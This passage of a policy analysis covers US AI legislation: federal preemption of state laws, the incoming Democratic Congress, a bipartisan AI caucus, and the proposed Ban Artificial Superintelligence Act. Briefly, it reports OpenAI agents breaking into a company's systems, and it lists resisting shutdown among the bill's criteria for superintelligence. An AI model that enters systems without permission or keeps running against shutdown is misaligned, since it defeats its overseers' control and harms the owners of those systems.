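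If the federal law were only a floor, the alliance would have much less reason to split. People worried about catastrophe would get federal rules and could still seek stricter ones from the states. But the industry would lose most of what it was supposed to get in exchange, because companies would have to comply with both the federal law and every stricter state law.

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that someone would also have to decide which laws were "more protective". New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but does not require outside audits. If the federal law required audits and allowed more time for reports, New York's law would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. A judge might uphold New York's deadline if the laws were compared duty by duty, but strike it down if they were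 compared as a whole.

### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption. Democrats have not settled who will write the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has been open to a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work from their own committees.

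Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead the caucus, which has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write bills and to find out quickly what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. A caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, but this one could provide Republican votes for bills that a committee has approved.

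Sanders wants to go much further. In September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress had created a federal agency to protect the public. Their criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to shut the AI down. If any one of these were enough, the ban might cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into a company's systems. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, supports a similar ban.

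Bills on present-day harms will compete with these proposals for Congress's time. Crowell & Moring expect the new majorities to press for bills on data centres, workers and civil rights as well as frontier models. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. If they took his advice, they would probably find it easier to pass a law on children or electricity costs than one on catastrophic risk, because Trump has already asked for laws on those two subjects.

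Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures, including a safety accord that he and the heads of several AI companies signed in September. If he vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Even with every Democrat's vote, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
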